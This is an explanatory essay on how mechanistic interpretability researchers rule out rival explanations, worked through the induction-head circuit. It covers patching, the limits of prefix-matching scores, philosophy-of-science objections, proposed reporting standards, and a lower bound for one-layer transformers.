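# Ruling out alternative explanations in mechanistic interpretability

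## Mechanism-level claims and the induction circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses the method the network uses to produce them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering that method to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

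Claims about a network can concern its behaviour or its mechanism. For example, a language model that has processed "Mrs Dursley" near the start of a text may predict "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. Anyone who can run the model can check this behaviour by feeding in the text. A mechanism-level hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts produce the behaviour, and how. The output alone cannot settle it, because quite different mechanisms could produce the same output. A rival explanation is another account of the same behaviour or experimental result that is incompatible with the first.

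Probably the best-known mechanism-level hypothesis about language models concerns the induction circuit, a pair of components in different layers that together continue a repeated sequence. The hypothesis is that the later component works only because it receives the earlier one's output. The circuit is small enough to work through by hand, given a little background on how these models operate.

### Transformers, attention heads and the residual stream

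A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that might come next. The model is usually a transformer, which first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it, so every position carries a running sum called the residual stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this sum into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

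Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different components can write to separate parts of it without disturbing each other. A single position can therefore hold two facts at once, for example "the token here is B" and "the token before this one was A".

Most transformers alternate two kinds of layer. The MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) treat every position separately. The attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At every position $t$ a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights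 that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. When $a_{t,j}$ is large, researchers say the head attends from position $t$ to position $j$.

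A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while its values and output matrix determine what information it moves and what effect that has. Because the two steps use different weights, a head can select a position based on one property and copy a different property from it, as induction requires.

Researchers test claims about a model's components by intervening on them. Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative (zero, an average, or its value on another input) to see what changes. Activation patching records an activation on one input and inserts it into a run on another. Path patching limits this to a single connection, so that one later component receives the inserted activation while the other routes stay fixed.

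### The circuit on four tokens

In the text A B C A, the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, and the only clue to the next token is the text itself. B followed A earlier, so B is the sensible guess.

The first component of the circuit is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes that token's identity into a separate part of the current position's residual stream. The second component, an induction head in a later layer, computes its keys from this record and its query from the identity of the current token, which is A at position 4.

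| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head | Match with the query "A" from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

Only position 2 matches. If a match scores 5 before the exponential and a mismatch scores 0, the attention from position 4 to position 2 is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98. The value at position 2 carries the identity of its token, B, and the output matrix writes it in a direction that the unembedding converts into a higher logit for B. The head uses the record "preceded by A" only to find position 2 and does not copy it to position 4.

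Elhage and colleagues call the one-step shift of the keys the central trick of induction heads. Without it, a query for A would match positions 1 and 4, which hold A itself, and the head would copy A. They use the term K-composition for the arrangement in which an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys.

At positions 2 and 3, the head has no earlier match to attend to, because B and C have not occurred before. When there is no match, trained heads mostly attend to the first token, often a special start marker, and add little to the output.

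In this toy case, setting the previous-token head's output to zero empties all four keys. Every position then gets a quarter of the attention, and since A occupies two of the four positions, the induction head raises A more than B. Patching uses a second text, D B C A, in which A has no earlier occurrence and the circuit makes no particular prediction. Inserting the record "preceded by A" from the first text at position 2 makes the induction head attend to that position and raise B, although the token at position 1 is still D. If B still rises when the inserted record reaches only the induction head's keys, the effect runs through that connection.

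Real heads don't match the idealized induction circuit exactly. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also attended less strongly to the current token and the token two positions back.

### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a model with hundreds of heads, researchers feed it random tokens, repeat the same sequence, and measure how much each head attends to the position that induction would pick out. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, write the score out in full. The input is a start marker at position 0, then $N$ random tokens, then the same $N$ tokens again. For head $h$ in layer $l$,

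$$\mathrm{PM}(l,h) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a^{l,h}_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

The token at position $t$ in the second copy first occurred at position $t-N$, so $t-N+1$ is the position right after that first occurrence. The sum leaves out the last token, whose first occurrence is at the end of the first copy. Fedorchenko and Alumäe use $N = 50$ and average over 40 sequences. A head that always attends fully to position $t-N+1$ scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly over such an input would score a little over 0.01. On A B C A B C, without a start marker, the idealised circuit above scores about 0.98.

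Testing on repeated sequences of random tokens rules out one alternative explanation for why a head looks like an induction head. On ordinary text, a head could look like one by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next, whether or not the current word had occurred before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses random sequences for this reason, because only the repetition makes one token a more plausible successor than another.

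Protocols for measuring the prefix matching score differ slightly. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times, leaving out the most and least common tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) also uses four copies, and its algorithm adds up the attention to the positions after all earlier occurrences of a token. These variants measure nearly the same thing, but *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the name for a different quantity. In the sequence A B C A, its score is the attention from the second A to the first A, which an ideal induction head ignores. A head could therefore score high on this version and near zero on the other. The formal definition in Olsson and colleagues has added to the confusion. It is still easy to misread after they corrected its wording in September 2022, though they explain clearly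 that the head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) avoids the problem by calling this quantity a next-token matching score, to distinguish it from a score for heads that copy whole concepts and attend to a concept's last token.

Under any of these protocols, the prefix-matching score measures only attention, and a head can attend to the right position without copying the token there. Olsson and colleagues therefore compute a separate copying score, from −1 to 1, which measures how strongly a head's direct effect on the logits favours the token it attends to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helps with translation between English, French and German, scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, perhaps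 because later layers have to process its output further before it affects the prediction.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "induction head" for heads in small attention-only models (transformers without MLP layers) and explained those heads by the mechanism just worked through. Less than three months later, Olsson and colleagues conceded that the earlier paper had been vague about the exact definition, and defined an induction head by its behaviour, as a head that shows prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They wanted one definition for models of every size because they meant to argue that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions from earlier text in the same input. They chose a behavioural definition because tracing a mechanism through the weights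 becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers.

The definition of an induction head determines whether "induction heads depend on a previous-token head" is an empirical claim. Under the behavioural definition, researchers can test it by finding the heads that score high, disrupting the previous-token head, and checking whether the high-scoring heads still work. Under a strict mechanistic definition, the claim is true by definition, because a head that worked without a previous-token head would not count as an induction head. The open question is then how many of the heads that behave like induction heads contain the mechanism.

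Elhage and colleagues note that models which keep positional information in the residual stream can also implement induction by a second algorithm, pointer arithmetic. On the sequence A B C A, an earlier head would attend from position 4 to the first A and bring back its position, 1. The later head would turn this into a query for position 2 and copy the B there. The later head's prefix-matching score could be just as high, with no previous-token head involved. Elhage and colleagues treat the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head and allow for more complicated ones, so their usage is looser than the strict definition later readers took from them.

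In small models the two definitions roughly coincide. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head in their two-layer model read from each first-layer head, and found substantial K-composition with only one, which attends to the previous token. They wrote that the induction heads were "totally reliant" on this head, but a software bug had affected the measurement. After correction, the previous-token head was still as important, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues used the weights of small attention-only models to compute how well each head is set up to match tokens through earlier previous-token heads, and the result correlated well with the prefix-matching score.

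Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more direct test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss (the model's prediction error) caused by ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description of attention is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but clearly incomplete for the induction head, even in models this small.

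There is less evidence for large models, and the literature often switches from one definition to the other. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood, describes how texts usually introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit, then cite evidence about heads identified by their scores. Fedorchenko and Alumäe's work on speech recognition is a recent example. Their system feeds speech into a frozen language model. When they blocked the ten heads of Llama 3.2-3B with the highest prefix-matching scores from attending to the speech, the word error rate rose from 3.3–3.6% to 7.1–8.3%, while blocking ten random heads from the same layers did not change it. This is decent evidence that the system uses the top-scoring heads. The paper also explains induction heads by a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but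 none of its experiments interferes with such a head, and its results would look the same if the top-scoring heads found their targets in some other way.

A high induction score on random tokens is also weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) maps the heads that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, and should continue with the other person's name. Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9 (layer, then head), have among the five highest induction scores in the model. On these sentences, they affect the prediction indirectly, through intermediate heads that steer a later group of heads, which copy the name. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that two heads in that later group also score in the model's top tenth on both prefix matching and copying. All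 four therefore pass as induction heads by behaviour, even though they do different work. The post suggests that many heads may do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave nothing else to use.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both founding papers, uses "induction circuit" in his glossary of the field to mean the two-head mechanism and "induction head" to mean any head that passes the behavioural test. Under these definitions, whether a given induction head belongs to an induction circuit is an empirical question.

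### Four senses of "necessary"

Even with the definitions fixed, the statement that a previous-token head is necessary for induction can mean four different things.

Saying that a previous-token head is necessary may mean that no transformer of a given design could continue repeated sequences without one. This is a claim about what the architecture can compute, and a single working counterexample refutes it. The claim can be true even when a model doesn't need a particular previous-token head, for instance because it has two and either is enough for the induction head.

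The claim may instead be that one trained model uses its previous-token head whenever it continues a repeated sequence. Ablation and patching can test this claim. A model can rely entirely on such a head even though the task does not require one. Pointer arithmetic would also have worked, but training happened to produce the solution that uses the head.

A third possibility is that the model needed the head during training, and that without it the induction head would have formed much later or not at all. This could be true even if the finished model no longer uses the head. Testing the claim requires intervening while the model is learning, because ablating the head after training cannot show whether the induction head needed it to form.

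Lastly, someone may mean that every model capable of induction contains a previous-token head. This follows if induction requires one. But finding the head in every model wouldn't show that induction requires it, because the head might just be part of the solution that is easiest to learn. Nor would it show that models use the head for induction, since knowing the previous token also helps predict ordinary text, and a model could have learned the head for that purpose alone.

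## What it takes to rule out a rival explanation

Suppose researchers find a head with a high prefix-matching score and want to know how it locates its target. It may use the output of a previous-token head, as in the induction circuit, or it may use pointer arithmetic and look for a position that an earlier head supplied. To decide, the researchers run the model on a text with a repetition, but compute the head's keys using the previous-token head's output from an unrelated text. The head should still attend to its target if it uses pointer arithmetic, which doesn't depend on that output, but not if it belongs to an induction circuit. The head stops attending to its target, so the researchers conclude that it belongs to an induction circuit.

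This is an eliminative argument, which supports one explanation by showing that its rivals fail. It has four premises:

1. The listed explanations are the ones worth considering.
2. They predict different results for this test.
3. The intervention changes only what the researchers mean it to change.
4. The result matches one prediction and not the others.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The main objections to them come from the philosophy of science and are much older than neural networks.

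### Objections to the four premises

The hardest premise to defend is probably that the list is complete, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory after eliminating every competitor they could think of, only for a later generation to accept another theory that fitted the same evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from interpretability, in which two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how networks compute group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes modular addition. A third paper found both partly correct, so refuting one account would not have made the other right.

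Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most scientists because they know all the parts of the system. An attention head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends, depend only on what the embedding and earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, plus positional information that many models add inside the head. So researchers can divide up the possibilities instead of listing theories. For example, an induction head either needs information about the preceding token in its keys or it doesn't. These two options cover every case, but they support a much weaker conclusion than "this previous-token head feeds this induction head". Each detail added to the claim again allows for alternatives that no one has thought of.

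Rival explanations may also predict the same result. For example, an induction head may find its target using information about earlier tokens that comes from either a previous-token head or a head that attends to the last several tokens. Patching everything that earlier heads contribute to the keys will make the induction head lose its target in both cases, but patching each head's contribution separately would distinguish them. When no available test separates two explanations, researchers can only claim that one of the explanations that fit the evidence is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls this set of explanations an equivalence class. Formal results show that such sets can contain quite different circuits.

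The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. It also tests assumptions about the instruments, and a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong. This is a problem for the premise about the intervention, because the patch in the example is an instrument. The head may lose its target because the inserted vector gives it an input unlike any it received in training. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, add that a patch can take effect through a parallel route that is dormant in normal operation.

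The same problem affects the usual score for circuits, faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit preserves the model's output when researchers replace the computation outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that this replacement changes the circuit's environment, and that two circuits may respond differently to the change. The circuit that performs better under intervention can then score higher, even if it reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well.

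Researchers can answer Duhem's objection by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. One control is to patch in the previous-token head's output from a text that differs elsewhere but has the same token just before the target. If patching itself causes the damage, the induction head should lose its target here too. A stronger check is to move the record "preceded by A" to a new position, as in the D B C A example. Damage could easily make attention collapse, but it would rarely shift attention to exactly the position the hypothesis predicts.

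Whether a result matches a prediction depends on what researchers measure. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study scores each component by how much patching it raises the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the important components have almost no effect, or a negative one. For example, suppose both labels have a logit of 1 and one irrelevant token has a logit of 3, which gives "urgent" a probability of 0.11. A patch that only lowers the irrelevant token's logit to 0 raises that probability to 0.42, although the two labels' logits remain equal.

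Choosing the metric before seeing the results prevents the worst of this. Ruling out noise also requires a reference distribution, which shows how large an effect can arise by chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) criticises earlier tests of whether circuits are minimal and complete for lacking one. A simple way to build one is to repeat the intervention on random components, as Fedorchenko and Alumäe did when they blocked ten random heads from the same layers.

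### Four kinds of rival

Sorting rivals by where they disagree with the hypothesis makes it easier to notice a gap in the list.

| Kind of rival | Version for the induction head | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Another component | A head that attends to the last several tokens supplies the record | Patching only the previous-token head's contribution redirects the attention |
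| Another algorithm | Pointer arithmetic | Changing the record in the keys redirects the attention, and changing the position supplied to the query does not |
| A common cause | The two heads respond to the same earlier signal and do not interact | Changing only the connection between them changes what the induction head does |
| An artefact of the intervention | The patch disrupts the head whatever it contains | A patch that preserves the relevant record leaves the attention in place |

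A common cause mainly threatens observational evidence. If a previous-token head and an induction head are active on the same texts, one may feed into the other, or both may depend on something earlier. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Intervening on the activations could settle whether they affect the refusal, whereas more observations of the same kind would not.

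An artefact explains the experimental result but not the model's behaviour, so researchers need to consider it even when they have no other theory of how the model does the task.

Two mechanisms can also coexist, in which case they aren't strictly rivals. A head might combine previous-token records with pointer arithmetic. If the head loses the target after the patch, pointer arithmetic isn't sufficient under those conditions, but it might still contribute. A partial loss would be even harder to interpret, because the head could be using both mechanisms or the intervention could be incomplete.

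### What a result does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a result $E$ on the odds between a hypothesis $H$ and a rival $R$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that the induction circuit and pointer arithmetic start with even odds, and that a high prefix-matching score has a 95% chance under each. Observing a high score then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so they stay even. Ten more texts with the same result wouldn't change them either.

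The patching experiment separates the two explanations better. If the head would lose its target 90% of the time under the induction circuit and 10% of the time under pointer arithmetic, seeing it lose the target makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of the induction circuit. If the patch is crude enough to disrupt half of all pointer-arithmetic heads, the odds are only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

The calculation also illustrates Stanford's objection. Suppose the induction circuit and pointer arithmetic each start at 40%, and the remaining 20% goes to an explanation that nobody has described but that also predicts the loss with 90% probability. The result nearly eliminates pointer arithmetic, which drops to 7%, while the induction circuit rises to 62% and the undescribed explanation to 31%. But it leaves the odds between those last two unchanged at 2 to 1.

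### Strong inference and severe tests

In "Strong Inference" (*Science*, 1964), the biophysicist John Platt advised researchers to write down several hypotheses, cleanly carry out an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one, and then repeat the process on refined versions of the remaining hypotheses. He thought that fields that did this systematically, such as molecular biology, advanced faster than others. For the induction head, Platt's method means choosing the key patch over another measurement of prefix matching, and then asking which earlier head supplied the record. Duhem had already doubted that physics could have such crucial experiments, because a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possible explanation.

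The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would probably have failed it had it been false, and only passing a severe test supports the claim. Severity is hard to calculate exactly because a claim can be false in ways that nobody has listed. Weak tests are still quick to spot. Prefix matching is one, because a head that uses pointer arithmetic would pass it too.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies severity to interpretability methods. Researchers should test a method on systems whose design they know, to learn how likely it is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. For such systems, Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, and Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights. One could build a transformer that continues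 sequences by pointer arithmetic, run the key patch on it, and count how often the method wrongly reports an induction circuit. The count may understate the method's errors on ordinary models, because a built network can be much tidier than a trained one.

Severity requires more than falsifiability, because a falsifiable claim may have passed only tests that its rivals would also have passed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a definition under which a valid mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that many current interpretations fall short of such standards.

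### Finding and checking a circuit with the same method

Many studies search for the circuit with the highest faithfulness and then report its faithfulness as evidence. This is weak evidence because the search chose the circuit for that score. Suppose a wrong circuit has a 5% chance of reaching the required score, and a search tries 100 wrong circuits whose scores are independent. The chance that at least one reaches it is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or over 99%. Real candidates overlap, so their scores are not independent, but searches also try far more than 100.

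Checking the circuit on new texts catches errors due to luck with the original texts, but not errors due to a biased intervention, which would favour the same wrong circuit on the new texts too.

*MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to search for circuits, acknowledges that a circuit with high faithfulness may be an artefact of the agents' reward. It therefore adds three checks. The circuit should contain the components that earlier human analysis identified, removing it from the full model should destroy the behaviour, and a random subgraph of the same size should do much worse. The random subgraphs rule out the possibility that any circuit of that size would work as well. Agreement with human analysis is not fully independent evidence. People found the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, for instance, by patching activations, so a bias in patching could affect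 both sides of the comparison.

### Proposed standards and audits of the literature

Several recent proposals would oblige researchers to defend some of these premises explicitly. The most technical one concerns what counts as a match between an explanation and a network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, treat an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network, together with translations between activations and the program's symbols. For every step $i$, their first axiom requires

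$$\Pr_x\left[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_0(x))\right] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $t_i(x)$ is the network's activation after $i$ steps on input $x$, $h_i$ is the first $i$ steps of the program, $\alpha_i$ translates activations into symbols ($\alpha_0$ does this for the input), and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error rate. Another axiom makes the same comparison for each step alone, starting from the network's previous activation. The remaining two axioms replace the network's steps with the program's, one cumulatively and the other one step at a time, and require that the final output rarely change. The cumulative versions matter because small errors can compound.

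Their main example shows why comparing outputs isn't enough. They trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true, and it was 99.76% accurate. They concluded that the first layer parses the clauses and that 34 neurons in the second layer test possible assignments of true and false to the variables. They then compared two accounts of these neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active whenever at least one assignment from a certain set makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to reduce a neuron's activity.

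| Account of the neurons | Error in predicting the neurons' state | Outputs changed by substituting the account |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler account | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simpler account does slightly better on the output test, so anyone who compared only outputs would have preferred it, but it is much worse at predicting what happens inside the network.

A weak point of the axioms is that the analyst chooses the translation. Palumbo and colleagues also checked a published explanation of how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. When they counted two intermediate states as equal if both had the same effects downstream, the explanation passed with an error bound of 0.03%. When they instead rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, the error for the second step was 100%. The first, more lenient criterion nearly reduces the internal comparison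 to a comparison of outputs. They acknowledge this trade-off and say that their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. The axioms also set no threshold for $\varepsilon$ and do not require a comparison with any rival explanation.

Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the experiment would single out the claimed mechanism. For activation patching, the assumptions are that the circuit includes every route that matters, that the patch activates no dormant parallel route, and that the metric captures the property in question. Under their protocol, a paper would state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. A separate section would list the assumptions, how each could fail, and what would follow if it did.

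Lin and Liu first audited ten papers. None had a dedicated section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so partially. Lin and Liu then audited 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of these papers substituted scores for assumptions in the same way, depending on how disagreements between the two coders were resolved.

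The larger audit is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders had only titles, abstracts and basic publication data, and an abstract can't show whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. The audit would have found no such sections even if every paper had one, so it was not a severe test. The coders also agreed little on whether papers disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclear current papers are, but clear agreement that the assumptions were missing would have strengthened it too. The audit of ten papers is better evidence, though only one person coded them. Because Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, the audit can illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

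Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend much on these counts, because a reader can't judge what a patching result excludes without knowing what the researchers assumed. A more practical objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, which Lin and Liu rely on reviewers to prevent. Their protocol also lets authors meet the requirement for each assumption by stating what finding would count against it, so a paper could comply without testing any rival explanation.

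Joshi and colleagues focus on the wording of claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. They recommend that a claim be on no higher a rung than its evidence, and that researchers name the quantity they measured, the interventions they used and the equivalence class that remains. Showing that patching a set of components changes a behaviour doesn't establish that those components are necessary for it, or that no others could produce it. Of these proposals, theirs addresses rival explanations most directly, because its checklist has a line for alternatives the study has not ruled out.

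In a pilot audit of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that the wording of 53.5% of 185 claims could imply more than the method showed, or 47% if they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate averaged 64% in the 16 papers on circuit discovery. Language models did most of the labelling, under human oversight. When seven models relabelled the claims independently, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Labellers were also instructed to treat hedged claims as if they were unhedged, and to class "encodes" as counterfactual language, although the paper's checklist classes "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The audit is therefore evidence that loose wording is common, but it doesn't support a precise figure. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of whether the papers' findings are reliable.

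Joshi and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about counterfactuals, which they call largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can run a network twice on the same text, once with an attention head intact and once without it, whereas a medical trial can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time. It is still an open question what to hold fixed and what to put in the head's place, as Joshi and colleagues also stress.

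Lan and colleagues doubt that individual papers can do this work and propose continuous review after publication. Researchers would post replications, failed replications and small objections on a shared platform, derive guidelines from them, and trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. As a demonstration, they had a language model check a toy explanation of the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* for evidence on ten criteria, but they did not audit the literature. The explanation met eight criteria but lacked evidence that the circuit is stable across random seeds or across arbitrary choices made while pruning. Such a tool checks whether a text reports evidence, not whether the evidence is sound, and none of the ten criteria covers whether anyone tested a named rival. The platform would also need many active users, which Lan and colleagues concede they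 don't have. They respond to the objection that standards would come too early for such a young field by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes numerical scores instead. Its necessity score is the fraction of performance on a behaviour that the model loses when researchers ablate a set of components, and its sufficiency score is how much performance remains when only those components are active. A specificity score measures the effect on other behaviours. The paper also recommends repeating the analysis with several random seeds. These scores would make studies easier to compare, but a high necessity score shows only that one trained model depends on the components under one kind of ablation. A previous-token head could have a necessity score close to 1 because the induction head uses its record of the previous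 token, or because removing it disrupts some other computation that the induction head needs.

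## Whether the task requires an earlier head at all

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction needs two layers. In the first layer, an attention head's key can reflect only the token at its position and the position's number. On the text A B C A, the head should pick position 2 because an A comes before it, but the key at position 2 contains no information about that A. They conclude that an earlier head must write that information there.

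The argument works for a single head that finds its target by attending to it. But a one-layer model might get the right answer some other way, for instance by combining many heads, none of which attends to the target. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every one-layer transformer.

### A lower bound for one-layer transformers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give such a proof, with a condition on the model's size. In their version of the task, the model receives $n$ tokens. At each position it must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They measure a transformer's size by the product of its number of heads $h$, its embedding dimension $m$ and the number of bits of precision $p$ in its calculations. If a one-layer transformer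 solves the task for every text of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that its size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to $\log n$. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the minimum size for one layer, but adds only a constant amount to the size that is enough for two. This is the sense in which a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger.

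The proof relies on INDEX, a problem from the study of how much two people must communicate to compute something together. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name her $i$-th bit. She doesn't know $i$, so her message has to determine all $k$ bits. If the message had fewer than $k$ bits, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them when $i$ is a position where they differ.

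Sanford and colleagues turn INDEX into an induction task by interleaving what Alice and Bob know. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before her $i$-th bit and zeros in the other odd positions, and the text ends with a second question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob has the number 2, the text is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
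| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

At position 7, the correct output is the token that followed the earlier question mark. That token is 0, Alice's second bit, so a transformer that solves the induction task also answers Bob's question.

Now suppose the transformer has only one layer, and that Alice and Bob both know its weights. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average of the values, which splits into Alice's positions and Bob's:

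$$Y = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} w_j v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} w_j + \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp(q \cdot k_j)$$

The query $q$ comes from the final question mark, which both of them know. Each key and value depends only on its position and the token there, so Alice can compute her two sums without knowing any of Bob's tokens. She sends Bob the weighted average of her values, a vector of $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. Bob combines these with his own sums to get the head's output. Rounding Alice's numbers to $3p$ bits is accurate enough, so she sends at most $C\,hmp$ bits for all $h$ heads, where $C$ is a constant. No message shorter than $k$ bits can work, so $C\,hmp$ must be at least $k$, which is $(n-1)/2$.

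A one-layer transformer fails because each head reduces all of Alice's bits to $m+1$ numbers, and Bob's question mark doesn't affect which bits those numbers preserve. A second layer removes this obstacle because its keys at Alice's positions can depend on the tokens just before them, which Bob chose. Alice can then no longer compute her sums without knowing Bob's tokens.

The bound still holds with MLP layers before or after the attention layer, because the proof already allows any function of a single position in both places.

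### What the bound leaves open

The condition on size is necessary because a large enough one-layer transformer can solve the task. One head can attend equally to every position, with each value encoding both a token and its position. If the vectors have enough dimensions or precision, the whole text can still be recovered from their average. The final decoding step, which Sanford and colleagues allow to be any function, can then map that average to the answer. This design would be wasteful, and training is unlikely to find it, but it has no previous-token head, and its only head would score close to chance on prefix matching.

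The bound is also too weak to explain why one-layer models fail on short texts. A layer with 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and 16 bits of precision has a size of 147,456. Even if $C$ were only 1, the theorem would rule out such a layer only for texts longer than about 295,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary tightens the bound because each of Alice's symbols carries more information. With 50,000 possible tokens instead of three, the limit falls to roughly 19,000, but the usual tests for induction heads use about 100 tokens. One-layer models probably fail these tests because no single head can find the target and training doesn't discover an elaborate workaround.

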